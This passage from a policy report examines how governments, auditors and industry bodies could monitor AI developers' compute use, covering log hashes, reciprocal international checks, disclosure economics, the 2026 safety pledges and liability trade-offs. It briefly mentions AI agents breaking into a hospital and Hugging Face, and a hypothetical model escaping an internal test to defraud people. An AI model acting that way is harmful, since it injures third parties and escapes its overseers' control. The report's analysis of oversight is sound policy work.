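The law would then need a technical standard for converting chips, sorting jobs, formatting logs and sending hashes. Late standards were part of the reason the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. CALEA, which presumes that carriers comply if they follow their industry's standard, would be a workable model. A monitoring law could begin with logs and hashes, and add taps or power sensors if tests show that they work in a full-sized data centre.

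Someone would have to enforce the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing and tools. The paper adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

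Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly proposes that the government check companies first, then gradually transfer the work to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The House bill instead relies on private firms from the start. Its duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin, and the bill provides no public inspector to do the checks instead.

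Public inspection would cost little by the industry's standards. If thorough assessments of five companies cost $5 million each, the total would be $25 million a year, about 7 per cent of the PCAOB's budget. Hiring inspectors might be harder than funding the inspections, because the AI companies compete for the same engineers.

US law already makes it a crime to falsify a record to obstruct a federal matter, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But prosecutors must prove that intent, which was the difficulty in the Andersen case. The FRONTIER Act penalises material misstatements in some of the developer's reports, but does not make it a separate offence to give an IVO a false log. It requires the lead auditor and the IVO's senior assessor to sign their reports, but does not require an executive of the AI company to sign. A monitoring law should require an executive's signature and treat a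 missing or false record as a breach even without proof of intent, with a larger penalty if the falsehood was deliberate.

The IVO itself would face little liability. The bill forbids it to knowingly mislead the government but sets no fine for doing so, and the main sanction is losing its licence. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it also means that a careless IVO would face less liability than a careless financial auditor, which its client's investors can sometimes sue.

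### Compute abroad

A US law could make Alder account for the 2,000 chips it rents in another country, because Alder is an American company. But American inspectors could not enter the foreign data centre without the host government's consent. They would also have no authority over a foreign company that used no American chips and sold nothing in the United States.

Export controls can extend monitoring beyond a country's borders, because a government can attach conditions to the sale of a chip. Those conditions have little effect if the buyer can get chips elsewhere. A country that monitored only its own companies might also fear that rivals would catch up. Governments could address both problems by monitoring one another.

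*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that the political prospects for an AI agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Under reciprocal monitoring, two states accept the same checks on the same terms. Each would declare its large data centres and send the other hashes of their records. Each could then pick some of the other's records at random to be recomputed in a sealed facility, and ask to visit suspected undeclared sites. If one state refused a check, the other could suspend its cooperation.

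Domestic monitoring would make such an agreement easier, because companies would already have the logs. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust hashes that an American regulator had collected and passed on. It would want its own copy directly from the data centre, and it would want its engineers to inspect the equipment that produced the hashes.

If two states check each other's records, the state with more chips would have to accept more checks for both to have the same protection. Suppose one state has 10 million chips and the other has 2 million, and each record covers the same amount of computing. Then 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching a state that falsifies 1 per cent of its records. But 1 per cent represents 100,000 chips in the larger state and only 20,000 in the smaller one. To detect 20,000 chips' worth of false records in the larger state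 with the same confidence, its rival would need about 1,500 checks. The larger state's politicians might call it unequal treatment to have to accept five times as many checks.

Secret government work is even harder to negotiate over. Neither side is likely to let the other examine computers used to design weapons or break codes. An agreement could exempt a fixed number of military chips, but each side would then need to verify that number without seeing what the chips were doing. The exempt chips could also be used to train a forbidden model, so their total computing power would have to be small compared with what such a model needs.

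Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept reciprocal inspections, and that the inspections can end quickly. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries can still observe each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, but satellite images don't show which model a data centre is training.

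## Whether companies would accept monitoring without a law

AI companies already let outsiders check some things that no law requires them to show. OpenAI let METR's investigators in after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic was preparing files for METR when it found its January break-in. But no leading company is known to give an outsider a regular record of what its chips do. A company will volunteer such a record only if it expects the benefits to outweigh what it gives up by sharing it.

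### Reasons to volunteer

Companies that sell to cautious customers often pay for outside checks. Cloud companies pay for security audits, and in January 2025 Anthropic was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors who apply that standard check how a company handles AI risks, including who is responsible for them, but they do not count chip-hours. A bank that buys Alder's model wants its data kept safe, but has little reason to care how Alder divides the rest of its chips. The bank is more likely to ask for logs of the agents that work on its own systems.

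Monitoring could also make a company's promise to its rivals believable. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An audited record of OpenAI's compute use could support that claim, but the company has not offered one. No AI company is known to have opened its compute records to a rival's auditor. The nearest case was in mid-2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, but those tests couldn't show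 whether either company had slowed its research.

The evidence that companies volunteer in order to shape later rules is stronger. The state laws passed up to June 2026 mostly mirrored what companies already did, so a practice that a company makes common has a good chance of becoming law. Six companies acknowledged this possibility in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

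Liability gives companies a reason to accept monitoring and a reason to resist it. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If a customer's agent broke into the hospital, a log whose hash Alder had handed over in March would help clear Alder, but if Alder's own test did it, the same log would help the hospital win its case. There is no clear case of an AI company volunteering its activity logs to limit its liability, and because the publishers succeeded in getting ChatGPT logs, companies have a reason to keep fewer.

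### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies might disclose unflattering facts. Suppose that companies' safety records range evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and that customers pay more when they expect a safer company. If no company publishes its record, customers assume the average, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 then gains by publishing a record that customers can check. Customers then assume that the silent companies average 0.25, so companies above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

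The argument needs checking to be free. Boyan Jovanovic added a cost in 1982. If disclosure costs *c*, a company of quality *q* gets *q* − *c* by publishing. If every company below some level *t* stays silent, customers assume that a silent company has the average quality of that group, *t*/2. The company exactly at *t* does equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Companies that stay silent |
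|---|---|
| 0 | None, except possibly the very worst |
| 0.1 | The worst 20% |
| 0.3 | The worst 60% |
| 0.5 or more | All |

Even when disclosure is cheap, customers may not be as suspicious as the model assumes. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings in his data had labels and most of the fattier ones did not, as the model predicts. But sales of the fattiest dressings fell once labels were required, so some shoppers had not guessed how fatty the unlabelled ones were.

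The model expresses cost as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst records. Suppose the best record would bring Alder $1 billion more business than the worst. A $5 million audit would then cost 0.005 of that difference, and only the worst 1 per cent of companies would stay silent. But nearly all AI companies are silent about how they use their chips, so the auditor's fee cannot be the main obstacle.

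Companies would lose more from what rivals and opposing lawyers would learn. If publishing its compute account revealed plans worth $500 million, Alder would not publish it, even if its record were perfect. Publishing after a delay and rounding the figures would reduce this cost, and so would showing the account only to an auditor.

Several of the model's other assumptions also fail. One is that customers agree on what a good record looks like. An investor might welcome a company that spends 66 per cent of its compute on capability research, while a safety campaigner would object. Another is that the people who lose from a bad record can punish the company, but the hospital was not Alder's customer, so it had no purchases to withdraw. The third is that outsiders can check the claim, which is difficult because nobody has yet tried Dean and Larsen's procedure, which they themselves expect to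 produce errors of about 6 per cent.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that everyone knows the company has the information. This is reasonable for compute, which companies meter carefully, but not for incidents, because a company may not have noticed a break-in. Anthropic said nothing about its January break-in because it had not noticed it, and customers could not have distinguished its silence from concealment.

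### The promises of 2026

Some large companies are missing from the Paris Call, a declaration signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Their absence seems a weak test of the model, because companies signed at least two other sets of promises that autumn. A dash in this table means the company is not a named signer.

| Company | White House accord, September | Paris Call, November | Dumfries House Principles, December |
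|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | – | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | – | Signed |
| Microsoft | – | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | – | – |
| xAI | Signed | – | – |

The last column comes from LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, which describes ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

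Google's absence from Paris is weak evidence about its safety, because it signed the other two documents. Grossman and Milgrom's argument about disclosure also doesn't apply to signatures. It depends on a bad company being unable to fake a good record, but a careless company can sign a declaration as easily as a careful one.

In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agreed to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and said this should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore keep the promise without changing what it already does. The developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but the declaration does not provide for records that would confirm a shutdown.

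*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts ten companies and six countries as signatories, and notes that the United States and China did not sign. The Dutch government lists nine companies and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı) reports that the declaration stayed open to new signers, which probably explains the extra countries. Later signings don't explain why the Dutch list leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

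The White House accord is firmer about outside checks. Each company is to have an "independent external auditor" assess its internal controls, and a board committee is to read the auditor's reports. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". The companies would need far more information about one another's work to do that.

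### A promise withdrawn and a law supported

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful company stopped while less careful ones continued. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

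One can accept that argument and still conclude that a voluntary promise is least reliable when keeping it conflicts with the company's interests. Under voluntary monitoring, Alder could send hashes of its logs to an outsider for two years and stop in the month it had something to hide. Outsiders would notice, and would have more reason for suspicion than if Alder had never started. That makes a voluntary scheme somewhat better than it looks, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to begin.

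Anthropic could have promised to pause if its rivals did. That promise would not have required it to stop alone, but such a promise only works if each company can check the others, which takes something like an audited compute account. The February decision is therefore evidence against relying on individual companies' promises and, to a lesser extent, for monitoring that covers all of them.

OpenAI's position on federal law supports the same conclusion. On 15 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would make the largest developers submit to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had previously supported state laws but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. A company that declined to bear a burden alone may reasonably accept it when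 its rivals must share it. OpenAI also has more self-interested reasons for this position, since the bill would limit what the states can require and does not call for compute records.

No company appears to have published a compute disclosure in response to the call for them. The closest figures available are the rough breakdown of costs in Anthropic's stock market filing. Anthropic chose to seek a listing, but securities law then required it to describe its finances, and it could be liable for misleading investors.

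### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

FINRA, the private body that supervises US stockbrokers, is the usual model for self-regulation in AI. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch such a body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

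The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has yet specified its enforcement powers. This is the main difference from FINRA. US brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. If the new authority expelled Alder, Alder could carry on as before unless its customers or insurers insisted on membership.

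Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report by 李, cites The Information's account that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are expected to fall outside the first round of assessments. Chinese developers would presumably have no reason to join.

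Smaller companies fear being monitored on terms they did not write. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but smaller companies do have reason to worry about cost. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it on a $5 million yearly assessment, while Google would spend a negligible share of its revenue.

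A standards body could still help with monitoring by settling how to convert chips to a common unit and how auditors should receive hashes, which no single company can do. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role like this but argues from the history of finance that such bodies cannot replace public oversight.

### Legal protection in exchange for verification

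*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be audited every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

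Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't pay for frauds that callers commit. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke that certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. The threat is less convincing in an industry with about five leading companies. If three of them used the same certifier, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

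The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks the developer should be liable if, for example, a model escapes from an internal test and starts defrauding people. Most of the break-ins of 2026 began in companies' own tests, so companies would get no direct reward under the bargain for recording those tests. A certifier could still make such logs a condition of the certificate.

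In the hospital's case, the exception would also give Alder a stronger motive to change the account name in its log, because Alder would be protected if a customer had started the agent but not if its own staff had. A law that granted this protection should require the developer to have sent out hashes of the relevant logs before the dispute began.

Ball himself rejects compute as the basis for domestic AI governance. He argues that chips that can inspect their own workloads would create, at the very least, a government-mandated security vulnerability. That is a serious objection to inspection inside the chip, but it doesn't apply to a compute account or to hashes.

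Ball's scheme doesn't cover anyone who declines to join. Companies with few assets have little to fear from lawsuits, and foreign developers may be hard to sue in American courts, so both would gain little from the protection. Ball was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, which has since welcomed the FRONTIER Act's compulsory verification of the largest developers. Fathom also wants the government to be able to press companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

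### Government contracts and insurance

A government can set conditions for its suppliers that it has not managed to pass into law. Under the FedRAMP programme, cloud services for US federal agencies generally need an independent security assessment, followed by regular checks. Agencies could similarly ask AI suppliers for an audited account of their compute, but no government is known to do so.

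These conditions usually apply to the system the government buys. If Alder ran a separate service for federal agencies, an assessor could examine it thoroughly without seeing Alder's research chips. An agency could insist on records for the whole company, but a company that disliked the condition could give up the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop limits on military use of Claude, although it had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. That amount is about four days of Anthropic's spending on compute. The dispute also shows that a government may use its contracts to ask for fewer restrictions on AI instead of more oversight. Contract conditions would not affect companies that sell nothing to the government.

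A few companies have had their AI agents tested in order to get insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, arranges cover for businesses whose agents pass tests against its own standard. The voice-software company ElevenLabs was an early customer. But in 2025 several larger insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, because they could not estimate the losses. Good records of how often agents cause damage might eventually persuade some of them to cover AI again.

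The leading developers are the least likely to need an insurer's approval, because they can set aside their own money for claims. An insurer also pays only for losses up to the policy's limit. If a developer had $300 million of cover and an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurer would pay 3 per cent. It would therefore have good reason to demand logs that help prevent common, moderate losses, but much less reason to pay for monitoring aimed at a catastrophe.

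### When rivals agree on limits

Courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back their products, even if the rivals say the agreement serves the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, not one that would have reduced harm, but the engineers' case suggests that an American court might not accept this difference as a defence.

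The competition-law risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method of counting chip-hours should carry little risk, because each company can still use its chips as it likes. A private agreement to use no more than 15 per cent of compute for capability research is much riskier, because it directly restricts how hard they compete. Sharing information falls between the two. Ball warns that AI companies could break competition law by exchanging even safety information directly, and suggests that a government or private body pass it between them.

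Compute accounts make the antitrust problem worse. Disclosures every two weeks would let each company check whether the others were keeping to a limit. That would make a promise to slow down believable, but illegal cartels rely on the same kind of checking to enforce their agreements. An auditor could reveal less by reporting only whether each company was within the limit, but the agreement itself might still be unlawful. The companies would be much safer legally if Congress set the limit. US law generally allows rivals to lobby together for legislation, so they could jointly ask for a limit that they might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.
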